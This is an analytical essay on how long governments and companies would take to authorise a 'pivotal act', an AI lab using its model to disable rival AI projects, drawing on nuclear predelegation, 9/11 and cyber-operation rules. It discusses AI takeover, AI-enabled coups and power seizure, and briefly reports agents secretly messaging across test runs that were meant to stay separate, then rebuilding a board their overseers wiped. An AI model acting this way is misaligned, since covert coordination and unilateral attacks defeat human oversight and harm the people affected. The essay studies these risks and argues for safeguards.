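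Companies in fast-moving industries can decide more quickly. *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) compared eight small-computer makers in the mid-1980s. Eisenhardt's team interviewed the top managers and timed ten decisions, from the first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting, to a commitment to act. Four firms took six weeks to four months per decision, and the other four took six to eighteen months. The durations listed in the paper average 2.4 months for the fast firms and 12 for the slow ones, though its text gives averages of 2.8 and 14.

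The fast firms considered more options, and did so at the same time. One of them, which Eisenhardt calls Zap, needed cash and negotiated with several possible partners while looking into bank loans, venture capital and a share sale. When its preferred partner pulled out, it quickly made a deal with another, and the decision took three months in all. A slow firm, Presidential, spent nine months on a single product idea. When that failed, it needed five more months to find an alternative.

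Concentrating power in the chief executive made no consistent difference to speed. The autocratic head of a firm called Alpha worked alone on one idea for most of a year, and then the other managers opposed it. In all four fast firms, managers tried to agree, and if they could not, the chief executive decided after hearing everyone. Managers at another firm, Presidential, waited for a consensus and reached it about a year later, after several opponents had left the company. The National Security Council's rules are closer to the fast firms' method, since the president can decide when cabinet members disagree.

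The study covers only eight firms, and Eisenhardt developed the explanations from the same cases that support them. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a company in trouble may struggle both to decide and to keep good records. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that using less information or involving fewer people will save time.

The fastest of these decisions took six weeks, which is two days more than the laboratory has for everything. The decisions were about products and strategy, which the managers understood well. The fast teams also relied on up-to-date figures about sales, cash and competitors' moves, and a laboratory would have few such figures about a rival's unreleased model. But the laboratory would have a firm deadline to hurry its decision, which most business decisions lack.

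### When waiting is worthwhile

Waiting has value when an action is irreversible, such as deleting a rival's data, and more information may arrive. A company that waits can still attack next week if it keeps its lead.

Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of being good. A good plan gains 100 and a bad one loses 200, while doing nothing is worth 0. Acting now is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70.

Suppose a further test would show for certain whether the plan is good. The company would act only on a good plan, so the test raises the value to 90 if the company keeps its lead. With a 10% chance of losing the lead during the test, waiting is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81, which is better than acting now. With a 30% chance, waiting is worth 0.7 × 90 = 63, which is worse. The two choices are equal at about 22%.

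If the chance of losing the lead grows by one percentage point a day, a test is worth waiting for only if it takes at most 22 days. The result also depends heavily on the size of the possible loss. If a bad plan would start a war and lose 1,000, acting now is worth −10, and waiting is better no matter how likely the company is to lose its lead.

Some supporters of forceful action would object that doing nothing is far from harmless. Suppose that leaving the rival alone costs 100, because it will probably build something dangerous. Acting now is still worth 70, if the loss of 200 from a bad plan already includes that danger. With a 10% chance of losing the lead, waiting is now worth

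0.9 × (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100) − 0.1 × 100 = 62.

The company should then act at once. People who agree about the model's abilities may therefore disagree about delay because they fear different things.

This calculation justifies waiting only if the wait produces information. Kennedy's extra days in 1962 did, but the 47-day wait for Churchill in 1945 did not. Tests also rarely give certainty, and a nervous director can always ask for another one.

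### Adding the stages

When each stage must finish before the next begins, their durations add, so three reviews that average 4 days each take 12 days on average. If the reviews run in parallel, they take as long as the slowest one.

The slowest of three reviews usually takes longer than an average one. Suppose that the reviews are independent and that their durations follow an exponential distribution, which means that a review is equally likely to end in the next hour however long it has already lasted. On average, the first of the three finishes after 4/3 days, the second 4/2 days later and the last another 4 days after that. The expected total is

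4 × (1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 7.3 days.

Running the reviews in parallel saves almost five days on average, but the total time is still unpredictable. There is about a 14% chance that at least one review will take more than 12 days. The reviews may also not be independent. If all three lawyers are waiting for the same engineer to explain the model, that engineer's absence delays all three reviews.

Reviewers can also send plans back for a full repeat. If they return 30% of plans in each round, the average number of rounds is 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43. The expected total rises from 7.3 days to about 10.5 if the reviews run in parallel, and it rises by more, from 12 days to about 17, if they run one after another. About one plan in eleven needs at least three rounds.

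The chance of finishing on time matters more to the laboratory than the average does. Suppose it divides the 40 days among the seven stages, and each stage has a 90% chance of finishing within its share. The chance that all seven do so is only about 48%. An early finish at one stage can make up for a late one elsewhere, but only if the people at the next stage are ready to start early.

### What a second reviewer adds

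An extra reviewer usually adds time but can also stop a mistake. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) shows how the arrangement of reviewers affects the errors an organization makes. Suppose two reviewers judge independently, and each approves 80% of good plans and 30% of bad ones.

| Rule | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% |
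| Both of two must approve | 64% | 9% |
| Either of two may approve | 96% | 51% |
| At least two of three must approve | 90% | 22% |

If two reviewers each independently approve a plan with probability p, the plan passes with probability p² when both must approve and p(2 − p) when either one can. Sah and Stiglitz call the first a hierarchy and the second a polyarchy. A hierarchy stops most bad plans but also rejects more than a third of good ones. In a polyarchy, one overconfident person is enough to start a bad plan, a problem related to what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

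One approval should be enough if plans that the reviewers disagree about are worth trying on average. With the original gain of 100, loss of 200 and 90% chance that a plan is good, the value of a plan is about 76 if either reviewer can approve it and 56 if both must. If only half of plans are good, the values are −3 and 23, so it is better to require both approvals. A larger potential loss also favors requiring both, which is a strong reason to require several approvals for an attack that might start a war.

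The committee of three in the last row of the table decides by majority and makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer. It can also be faster than a pair that must agree, because it needs the third review only if the first two disagree. If the reviews take 4 days on average and run in parallel, the first two of three reviewers finish after about 3.3 days, while a pair takes 6 to finish. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) adds that requiring more votes from a committee of fixed size stops more bad projects but also more good ones.

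With enough reviewers in the right arrangement, an organization could in theory make almost no errors. Sah and Stiglitz say that cost prevents this, and they note that their basic model leaves out the time each extra level takes. The model also assumes that reviewers judge independently, but five officials who have all read the same mistaken briefing may give little more protection than one.

### Fast, middle and slow totals

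The table below uses the durations of past decisions to give a rough idea of how the stages might add up. It is only an illustration, since it combines unrelated cases and assumes that the stages happen one after another. The six days from the Cuban missile crisis are divided between the proposal and deliberation.

| Stage | Fast, in days | Middle, in days | Slow, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 25 (Soviet atomic test, 1949) | 42 (Mythos) | 365 (first London report to Moscow's research order) |
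| Proposal | 1 (missile crisis) | 12 (hydrogen bomb) | 130 (planning for Glowing Symphony) |
| Company approval | 1 (OpenAI's limits on Astra) | 11 (OpenAI's September restart) | 38 (OpenAI's largest run, still on hold) |
| Government deliberation | 5 (missile crisis) | 86 (Washington on the Syrian reactor) | 130 (hydrogen bomb) |
| Legal authorization | 1 (minimum under the statutes) | 36 (bin Laden raid) | 57 (Glowing Symphony) |
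| Allied consultation | 0 (allies informed afterwards) | 2 (limited request for bases) | 65 (British consent, 1945) |
| Order | 0 (Israel's raid on Syria) | 3 (written order to bomb Japan) | 4 (strike on Iran, 2025) |
| **Total** | **33** | **192** | **789** |

Only the fast total fits within the laboratory's 40 days, and recognition takes up three-quarters of that total. In the middle column, government deliberation is the longest stage, at 86 days. If legal review and talks with allies took place during deliberation, the middle total would fall from 192 days to 154, still almost four times the laboratory's 40.

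For a company that acted alone, the totals would be 27, 68 and 537 days. These totals are probably too low because the figures for company approval come from pauses and restarts, not attacks.

The columns can also be mixed, for example by combining a fast recognition with a slow legal review. Three durations for each of seven stages give 2,187 combinations. Only six total 40 days or less, and all six use the fast figure for every stage from recognition through legal authorization, so a single middling delay at any of those stages is enough to miss the deadline. If every combination were equally likely, the average would be 338 days, well above the middle total, because a few very long delays pull it up.

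But the combinations are not equally likely, because officials who believe they face a crisis will probably hurry at every stage, while those who doubt the laboratory will be slow throughout. This makes the fast total more likely than six in 2,187. It also makes the slow total more likely, though a decision that slow would probably never end in an order, since the laboratory's lead would have run out after about 120 days.

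## Authority granted in advance and other ways to save time

Governments can do part of the work of a decision in advance. They can write options, have lawyers review them and test the communications, but still leave the choice to the president. Or they can go further and pre-authorize an act, which means giving someone permission to carry it out later if certain conditions hold. Preparation is much less risky than pre-authorization because the president still looks at the actual situation before anything happens.

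### Nuclear launch and delegation

American nuclear launch procedure shows how much time preparation can save. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine could arrive much sooner. After officers confirmed the warning and reached the president, the president might have ten minutes or less to choose a response.

The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, so advisers do not have to agree. An analysis on The Republic of Agora (2025) describes a briefing for the president on whether an attack would achieve its aims and what its diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal implications would be. The briefing can take only minutes because planners have already chosen targets, lawyers have already reviewed the plans, and a military aide carries the options wherever the president goes. Crews only have to check that the order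 is genuine.

President Eisenhower also prepared for an attack in which nobody could reach him in time. In the mid-1950s he approved in advance the use of nuclear weapons for the air defense of American territory, and in May 1957 he approved broader guidelines. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes the detailed instructions that followed. Senior commanders could use nuclear weapons if, for example, a submarine launched missiles at the United States or a major assault threatened American forces abroad.

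After an attack on the United States or its forces abroad, the instructions required a commander to make every effort to reach the president that would not endanger the command. If the attack was only on forces overseas, commanders could strike the attackers but not Soviet territory, according to the National Security Archive. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also required the commander to respect any agreements with allies when retaliating from their territory.

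Eisenhower approved the instructions only in late 1959, about two and a half years after the guidelines. He kept tightening the language because he feared that a commander might assume the authority through accident or misinformation. Pre-authorization could save minutes in a war, but it took years to prepare. A laboratory that discovered a decisive capability in March and only then began such a process could not finish it by July.

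The delegation was also dangerous. If the Soviet Union and its allies had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war. Eisenhower worried that commanders would pass the authority further down, and said that giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected the instructions to leak to America's allies, who might then restrict American weapons or expel American forces. In response, Eisenhower let only six or seven commanders read them.

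Secrecy made the policy hard to challenge. Kennedy tacitly kept the instructions, and Johnson approved nearly the same ones in March 1964. During that year's election campaign, Johnson denied that any such authority existed. No commander ever used the authority, but this is weak evidence that it was safe, because none of the attacks it covered took place.

### The shootdown order of September 11

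An order that takes seconds to give can still arrive too late. On September 11, 2001, hijackers turned United Airlines Flight 93 toward Washington. The 9/11 Commission reconstructed how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran air traffic control, and the military responded.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:28 | Hijackers probably take control of the plane |
| 9:34 | FAA headquarters learns of the hijacking |
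| 9:49 | FAA staff are still discussing whether to ask for fighters |
| 10:03 | The plane crashes in Pennsylvania after passengers fight back |
| 10:07 | The military's northeastern air defense sector first hears about the flight |
| 10:10–10:15 | Vice President Cheney authorizes fighters to engage it |
| 10:18 | Cheney calls President Bush, who confirms the order |
| 10:31 | The air defense sector receives the authorization |

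An aide said Cheney decided in about the time a batter takes to decide whether to swing. Permission to shoot then took 16 to 21 minutes to reach the air defense sector. The Commission estimated that the plane, if it had not crashed, would probably have reached Washington before 10:23, at least eight minutes before the permission arrived.

The authorization never reached the sector's pilots. The sector commander did not pass it on because he was unsure of its ramifications, and other officers did not know how the pilots should carry it out. At 10:39 Cheney told Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, wrongly on both counts, that the pilots had their instructions and had already shot down a couple of planes.

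Meanwhile, the Secret Service had asked for fighters from a different base, outside the military chain of command. Some of these pilots had permission to decide for themselves whether to shoot, and neither Bush nor Cheney knew they were in the air.

The government had prepared for a different kind of hijacking. Officers understood that only the president or the defense secretary could order an airliner shot down, but their exercises assumed that a hijacked plane would come from abroad. They also had no reliable way to get information from the FAA, which didn't join the Pentagon's emergency call until 10:17. The FAA employee on the call had no responsibility for hijackings and could not reach the people making decisions.

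Faster communication could also have caused a disaster. At about 10:30 Cheney authorized fighters to attack another aircraft, reportedly only five to ten miles away, which turned out to be a medical helicopter.

An order to use the hypothetical laboratory's model would have to go from the White House to engineers at a private company, who are not part of any military chain of command. The engineers would need a way to check that the order was real and to ask what it covered, and this should be set up before the day of the attack.

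### Two sets of rules for cyber operations

The United States has already tried to speed up decisions about cyberattacks. The White House's 2012 *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy* (Presidential Policy Directive 20) required the president's approval for any operation likely to have "significant consequences", such as deaths, serious economic damage or retaliation against the United States. Agencies normally also needed the consent of the countries where the effects would occur. The Deputies and Principals Committees handled policy disputes that lower-level groups could not settle.

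PPD-20 contained a narrow pre-authorization. The defense secretary could respond to an imminent or ongoing attack without the president's approval if there was no time to get it. But the response had to be nonlethal and unlikely to have significant consequences. An attack on Chinese AI projects would not qualify because China might well retaliate.

In August 2018 President Trump replaced PPD-20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which is still classified. It allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for urgent operations, according to a Pentagon lawyer quoted in CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*. Whoever receives this authority can then settle questions that would otherwise go to the National Security Council.

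The number of operations apparently rose a lot. C4ISRNET's *New authorities mean lots of new missions at Cyber Command* (2019) quotes a senior defense official who could count on "less than two fingers" the operations conducted in eight to ten years under the old process. The official said there had been "many more" since August 2018 but would not say how many, as Lawfare also noted. Cyber Command's head later told senators that it had run more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 elections, according to CBS News' *U.S. launched "more than 2 dozen" cyber operations to protect election*. These figures may not count the same kinds of operation.

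Nobody has published approval times from before and after the change, so we don't know how many days NSPM-13 saved. CyberScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded 'operational success,' Federal CISO says* reports that a White House official called the new process much quicker. But Cyber Command was also gaining experience, and Congress had just given it clearer legal authority, both of which may also have sped up approvals. Operation Glowing Symphony took 57 days to go from concept to authorization, which is a poor guide to the current process but may still be a fair guide to an operation that many agencies oppose.

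The faster process left less room for objections. Lin (2022), in *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations*, cites a report that the Pentagon could override the State Department without giving a reason or telling the White House. The Biden administration planned to make the Pentagon keep both informed. Lin thinks that most cyber operations do not need a president's approval but that those with strategic effects should have it. A military official said in 2018 that "some things are always going to stay at the presidential level". Disabling a nuclear power's leading AI projects would almost certainly stay at that level, so NSPM-13 would probably do little to speed up a decision on the laboratory's proposal.

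A newer program, set out in the White House's August 2026 memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, lets approved companies hack foreign criminal groups under government control. One official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security review each operation and approve it in writing. They cannot approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to count as a use of force under international law. A law firm's analysis, *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, finds the approval process similar in many respects to that of NSPM-13.

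A laboratory in this program would already have a government contract, vetted staff and officials to call, but it would not have permission to attack a rival. The program covers only criminal groups that are not part of a foreign government. Officials might try to stretch that definition to include a Chinese company they accused of stealing American models, but destroying its systems could still count as a use of force.

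### Planning for an AI crisis

Governments have done much less of this work for AI. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments ask what they would need to be able to do in many different crises, instead of trying to predict the most likely one. One of its examples is an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers. Officials can work out now who would detect this, which agency would be in charge and what legal powers it would need to shut the model down.

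The method starts with a varied set of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. For each government capability, such as containing a model or coordinating with other countries, raters judge whether it applies to each scenario, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also score how well it would work and what harm it might do to others.

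In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 capabilities and judged that governments could not use most of them in time without specific preparation. The gaps were worst for loss of control and concentration of power. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, so one missing capability could ruin the response. These results are very tentative, because the researchers did the rating themselves and rated each capability at most twice.

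Agreed thresholds can also save time. Under an "if-then commitment", a company or government decides in advance that a particular test result will trigger a particular response, so officials do not have to start by debating whether the result matters. They may still argue over whether a model has crossed the threshold, and Mengesha and colleagues note that AI companies' published thresholds differ a good deal.

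Waiting for security clearances could easily use up the 40 days. A top secret clearance often takes months, so a company director who needs one in March may still not have it in July. Drills such as RAND's can cheaply reveal missing clearances, missing phone numbers and uncertainty about who is in charge. But they can also prepare people for the wrong event. Twelve of the fifteen scenarios the United States once used for national emergency planning involved terrorism, and Britain's plans for pandemic flu did not allow for the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms.

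Even good preparation would leave most of the delay. The middle estimate for all seven stages was 192 days. If officials finished the proposal, the legal review and the arrangements for sending the order before the capability existed, they would save 51 days and still need 141. They would spend most of that time coming to believe the claim and arguing about what to do.

A deadline with an automatic consequence could shorten the debate. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) wants AI safety laws to include default rules that take effect if an agency misses its deadline, like those Congress wrote for hazardous waste. She also describes a proposal, in a report for California's governor, to let the state order a dangerous model shut down. Defaults suit decisions to stop something, as in OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, but it would be much harder to justify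 launching an attack because a committee missed a deadline.

### AI as a staff member

AI systems could do much of the paperwork. In a few hours, a good model can draft a dozen options, a legal memo on each and a list of likely Chinese responses. US officials in 1962 needed days to turn the idea of blockading Cuba into a plan. Using AI would save the most time in the proposal and legal stages.

Officials would still have to decide whether to trust the drafts. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a discussion in which technology and regional experts considered an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. When the organizers offered them an AI assistant that could suggest military actions and explain the consequences, the experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it made its recommendations. They also wanted to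 compare its advice with that of the people in the room, so the assistant gave them more advice to consider.

AI has improved a lot since that workshop, and officials who use it every day may accept its advice faster. That could save time but make mistakes harder to catch. One participant compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, because people might be reluctant to contradict it. Chivvis and Kavanagh think training beforehand would help officials learn when to rely on a system.

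In the laboratory's case, officials would have a further reason to doubt the advice, because the best available adviser might be the model whose use they were considering, or a competitor's model that the attack would disable. They could ask several models from different companies, but would then have to deal with any disagreements.

Suppose a review takes 30 days, of which staff spend 12 on research and drafting and officials spend 18 on meetings and persuasion. If AI does the staff work ten times faster, that work takes 1.2 days. If people then need 3 days to check it, the whole review takes 22.2 days, about a quarter less. Even instant and perfect staff work could not bring the review below 18 days unless the officials changed how they worked.

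MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also expect AI advisers to help but think that human brains and institutional schedules will still limit the speed of good decisions. They give the example of the American drug regulator, which must normally announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. Its meeting on the Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. An AI system could have read the data in minutes, but the meeting would not have happened sooner unless someone had changed the schedule.

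AI also has no authority to approve an attack. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a summary of a June directive on AI in national security, says commanders and agency heads remain accountable for meeting their obligations. A president could let an AI system give the order under stated conditions, but that would be another form of pre-authorization, with the same problems.

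### What officials can sensibly approve in advance

Pre-authorization works best for events people can describe beforehand and recognize when they happen. Eisenhower's staff could write clear instructions about missiles launched from a submarine because everyone knew what those were. Nobody can write equally clear instructions for a model that does not exist yet. A narrow order, such as permission to disable three named data centers, might be useless by the time the model was ready. A broad one, such as permission to stop any rival that came too close, would leave nearly the whole decision to whoever held the model.

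The person who grants the permission also knows less than someone who decides later. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that a rival really is about to finish a decisive system. A warning system detects 95% of such cases, but has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm in a year when there is no danger. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the danger is real is only

0.02 × 0.95 / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 28%.

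A standing order to attack would therefore respond to a false alarm nearly three times out of four. If officials first spent a week on a check that rejected 90% of false alarms and 10% of real ones, the chance that an attack responded to a real danger would rise to about 78%. Whether that is worth a week depends on the size of the lead. Corn (2021), once Cyber Command's top lawyer, warns in *National Security Decision Making in the Age of Technology* that rushed decisions carry risks, but so does delay in the face of a growing threat.

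A government could avoid part of this tradeoff by pre-authorizing only steps that it can reverse. It could let officials bring in cleared engineers, test the model's claimed abilities and have lawyers start work as soon as a laboratory calls, which would save days or weeks at several stages. The president would still decide whether to attack.

Rivals may also react to a standing order if they learn of it. Supporters of deterrence might want China to know that the United States would sabotage a project that crossed a certain line. But a Chinese laboratory that knew the line could hide its progress, copy its model to many places before crossing the line, or ask its own government to attack first.

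## Whether slowness defeats a pivotal act or makes it safer

Even with good preparation, officials would probably need more than the laboratory's 40 days. A company that relies on a pivotal act may therefore get permission too late, though the same delay may prevent a disaster if the act is a mistake.

### The feasibility argument

The argument that slowness defeats a pivotal act has three premises and a conclusion.

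1. The act needs authorization.
2. Authorization takes weeks to months, or never comes.
3. Leads are short.
4. The chance to act therefore usually passes before anyone authorizes it.

Some acts need more authorization than others. A company could probably copy fifty willing researchers into software, as in the LessWrong entry's example, with only its own approval. The feasibility argument is much stronger against attacks, because a company cannot legally carry them out without a government.

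A small group could also attack without asking anyone. A chief executive and a few loyal engineers might agree in an evening, but the rest of the world could still stop them before they finished. In the 2014 online discussion that Grace led on Bostrom's chapter, Paul Christiano thought governments would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to let it take everyone else's. Grace noted that the United States might have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs, but that any small group involved would have found this hard.

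Christiano made an exception for a sudden jump in AI ability that surprised everyone. A model that could disable every rival in an hour might come from such a jump. In that case, slow procedures would hold back a company that obeyed the law but do little to stop one that didn't.

The claim that authorization takes weeks to months fits most of the historical cases, but officials might start early. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) argues that developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, so a system with an astonishing ability will follow others that were nearly as good. Officials who had watched those earlier systems might need little convincing. But even if this eliminated all 42 days of recognition from the middle estimate of 192 days, 150 would remain. Christiano also expects that there will be no strong consensus about catastrophically risky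 AI until it already poses a serious danger.

It is easier to calculate how short a lead has to be for the argument to work. The table is based on the earlier assumption that the laboratory spends 60 days making the model safe to use and 20 days carrying out the operation.

| Lead | Days left for all decisions | Estimates that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 40 | Fast (33 days) |
| 6 months | 100 | Fast |
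| 1 year | 285 | Fast and middle (192 days) |
| 2 years | 650 | Fast and middle |
| 3 years | 1,015 | Fast, middle and slow (789 days) |

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 of rivals catching up in six months to three years. The argument that slowness defeats a pivotal act fails for some of the longer leads in that range, but it works well for the leads of a few months that American companies have had recently.

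One successful attack might also not be enough. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a LessWrong post, objects that people now use the term for anything that delays advanced AI by a few years. A reader replied that a delay counts if someone has a plan for using it. If making AI safe took six years and each attack set rivals back by two, the government would have to approve three attacks, and rivals would expect the later ones.

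### Why people might not use their advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered whether a group with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to form a *singleton*, an authority with no rival in the world. He gave several reasons people might hold back.

People usually value each extra gain less than the one before. In Bostrom's example, a state can gamble all its territory on a 10% chance of making it ten times larger, with a 90% chance of losing everything. On average it would end up with what it had at the start (0.1 × 10 = 1), but few governments would accept that risk. An AI that valued every extra square mile equally would be indifferent to the gamble, and would take it at slightly better odds.

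People also follow moral rules and act out social roles, even when acting differently might get them more of what they want. They are often unsure what their actions will lead to. Revolutions that take power often fail to deliver what their leaders promised, which makes people wary of irreversible acts without precedent. Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI might see the consequences more clearly and hesitate less.

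Conspirators also have to fear one another. If 60 people out of 100 can seize power and exclude the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who expects this has a reason to keep the existing rules. Bostrom wrote that a single, unified AI would not have this problem.

Today's AI systems often work as many separate agents, but those agents may still cooperate easily. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) recounts that during OpenAI's summer incident, agents communicated across test runs that were supposed to stay separate. OpenAI wiped their message board, and they built a new one within days of the tests restarting. This is weak evidence about how agents would behave in a struggle for power, because these agents had no obvious reason to betray one another.

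Bostrom's last reason was that a nuclear attack on Soviet industry in the late 1940s would have killed huge numbers of people. *Superintelligent takeover*, Dialogue Review's summary of his chapter, adds that the public might not have supported it. But Bostrom expected a first strike to become much more tempting for a country that could disarm all others at the press of a button without killing anyone. He thought a future power with superintelligence and a large enough advantage would be more likely to use that advantage, even if people were still in charge. An attack that only disables computers is more like pressing that button than like a nuclear strike, so the unused atomic monopoly may be a poor guide to how much restraint to expect.

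### Yudkowsky's case for acting

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that waiting for institutions to solve the problem will end in disaster. Chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so he says that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. If the strongest developers all hold back, weaker ones will eventually gain the same ability. In his view, the leader cannot solve this by building only a weak, safe system, because such a system will not stop anyone else.

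Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that someone must use a powerful AI to prevent others from building a dangerous one, while very few are able to build one. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He does not propose doing this, but thinks it slightly overstates how powerful the AI would have to be. He also argues that no "weak" pivotal act exists, because any AI powerful enough to stop every other project would be dangerous if its designers had made a mistake.

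Yudkowsky expected all known pivotal acts to stay outside the range of ideas that politicians and the public take seriously. When Critch suggested that humanity as a whole should develop ways to shut down rogue AI, Yudkowsky told him to get gain-of-function research banned first, which should be far easier. This research includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous. In May 2025 President Trump paused federal funding for some of it, which is much less than a ban.

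If Yudkowsky is right about politics, the laboratory would wait for an authorization that never comes. His essay is mostly about whether anyone could build an AI that performs the act safely, and much less about who would order it. He writes that he would accept a system that performed the act with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. It is hard to imagine a board or a president signing such an order. Yudkowsky accepts the risk because he thinks nearly everyone will die otherwise, and officials would have to share that belief to agree with him.

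### Critch's and Christiano's objections

Critch thinks that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone could carry it out. A laboratory that intends to shut down all the others must hire people willing to break into other companies' property. Its chief executive would then have to worry that one of them might leave with a copy of the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company. Competitors who hear of the plan will fear for their safety and race to build such an AI first. The plan could therefore make everyone less careful for years, even if no government ever approves it.

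He thinks humanity should have shutdown devices that can destroy hardware in an emergency, but that AI companies should not be the ones to plan them. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that several states and companies could more safely build such a system in pieces, because no one would then change the whole world at once. This would need many more approvals than a single act, but governments could begin seeking them years before anyone had a decisive capability, when a slow committee would do much less harm.

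Yudkowsky replied that Critch's plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. His questions also matter for decision latency, because several governments would have to agree in advance on who could fire the devices and at whose computers.

In a 2022 essay answering *AGI Ruin*, Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act "misguided". He thinks safe AI systems could reduce the danger in many smaller ways. They could help with safety research, show people convincingly what unsafe AI can do, and use up opportunities that an unsafe AI would otherwise exploit to grow. None of these would need to be decisive, so a delay in one would not ruin the rest.

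He also argues that a company strong enough to ban powerful computers everywhere could impose any other rule it liked, so governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence and respond forcefully. Christiano thinks preferring this route to ordinary political influence requires extreme confidence about how governments work, which he believes Yudkowsky has not earned.

Christiano does not have great faith in institutions either. In 2019 he gave humanity even odds of rising to a challenge of this kind, and the response to COVID-19 lowered his estimate. But he still puts the chance of a political solution much higher than Yudkowsky puts the chance of survival. Much of their disagreement is about how suddenly AI will develop dangerous abilities. Institutions can learn from smaller failures if the abilities come gradually, but a single jump would make Yudkowsky's time limit hard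 to avoid.

### The safeguard argument

Delays that could defeat a good act could also stop a bad one. Each review gives someone a chance to find an error, which matters most when nobody can undo the act. Requiring consent also protects against one person acting alone on a mistaken judgment, a risk that grows with the number of people able to act.

Suppose that five companies could each disable all the others. Doing so would be harmful, but each company independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one attacks is

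1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*. The decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about the act, and that person is more likely than the others to be wrong. With six companies, as in Yudkowsky's forecast of one leader and five followers, the chance of a mistaken attack rises to 47%. With five companies, requiring unanimous consent would reduce the chance to one in 100,000.

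These figures assume that the companies make mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same analysis and always made the same error, the chance of an attack would be 10% under either rule. Real companies' mistakes would be partly correlated, since their managers read the same news and hire from the same universities.

Internal reviews can help even if the companies never talk to each other, as long as the reviewers have the power to block an attack. If each company had a second reviewer who caught half of its mistakes, the chance that at least one attacked would fall from 41% to about 23%.

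### Protection against a seizure of power

Consent also restrains people who know that an act would harm others. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom describes the danger that a state, a small elite or one person might gain a decisive technological advantage and use it to hurt everyone else or take enormous resources. He thought a singleton formed beforehand could have led to a more equal result. This is an argument for settling the rules before anyone knows who will be strongest.

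In the past, a person who wanted to seize power needed soldiers, officials and engineers, and enough of them could stop the plan by refusing. AI systems that replaced these people would remove this check. In 2023, OpenAI's directors could not run the company without its staff, but directors with a sufficiently capable model might not need most of the staff.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends rules requiring models to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. It also recommends that developers check their models for secret loyalties and keep even senior executives from using a version without safeguards. A model built this way would replace some of the human refusals that are lost when AI takes over people's work. It would probably also refuse to help the laboratory attack its rivals illegally, even if the laboratory's leaders believed the attack would save the world.

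Nearly everyone has an interest in such safeguards, including most of today's powerful people, who might lose out to a rival. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives this as a reason for optimism. But it warns that AI may replace human workers and leading developers may pull far ahead of everyone else, and that these pressures toward concentrated power may be hard to change. Few people have tried any remedies yet, so nobody knows which ones work.

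### When an organization is slow without being careful

The safeguard argument assumes that people use the extra time to check the plan. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* (Arnold, 2023) examines a common plan in which a company builds a weak AI, uses it to learn how to control a stronger one, and repeats the process. The plan is safe only if the company can recognize when to stop and then stops. Arnold argues that this is a management problem as well as an engineering one.

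Arnold thinks it matters that a company's leaders and best researchers truly believe in the danger, but that this is not enough. He works for the group that runs LessWrong and does not consider it reliable enough to build advanced AI. The group once broke the site's front page with faulty code on Petrov Day, which commemorates a Soviet officer who correctly judged a warning of nuclear attack to be false. The mistake did little harm, but such a group would need a very different culture to handle a dangerous model.

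Training alone may not create that culture. One reader replied that his wife had worked with COVID-19 in a high-security laboratory where everyone had passed a safety exam, but her colleagues still put off replacing filters when their protective suits signaled that it was time. He thought they had relaxed because nothing bad had happened yet. This is a secondhand story about one laboratory, but the OpenAI staff who let a test continue after the June 27 alert may have made a similar mistake.

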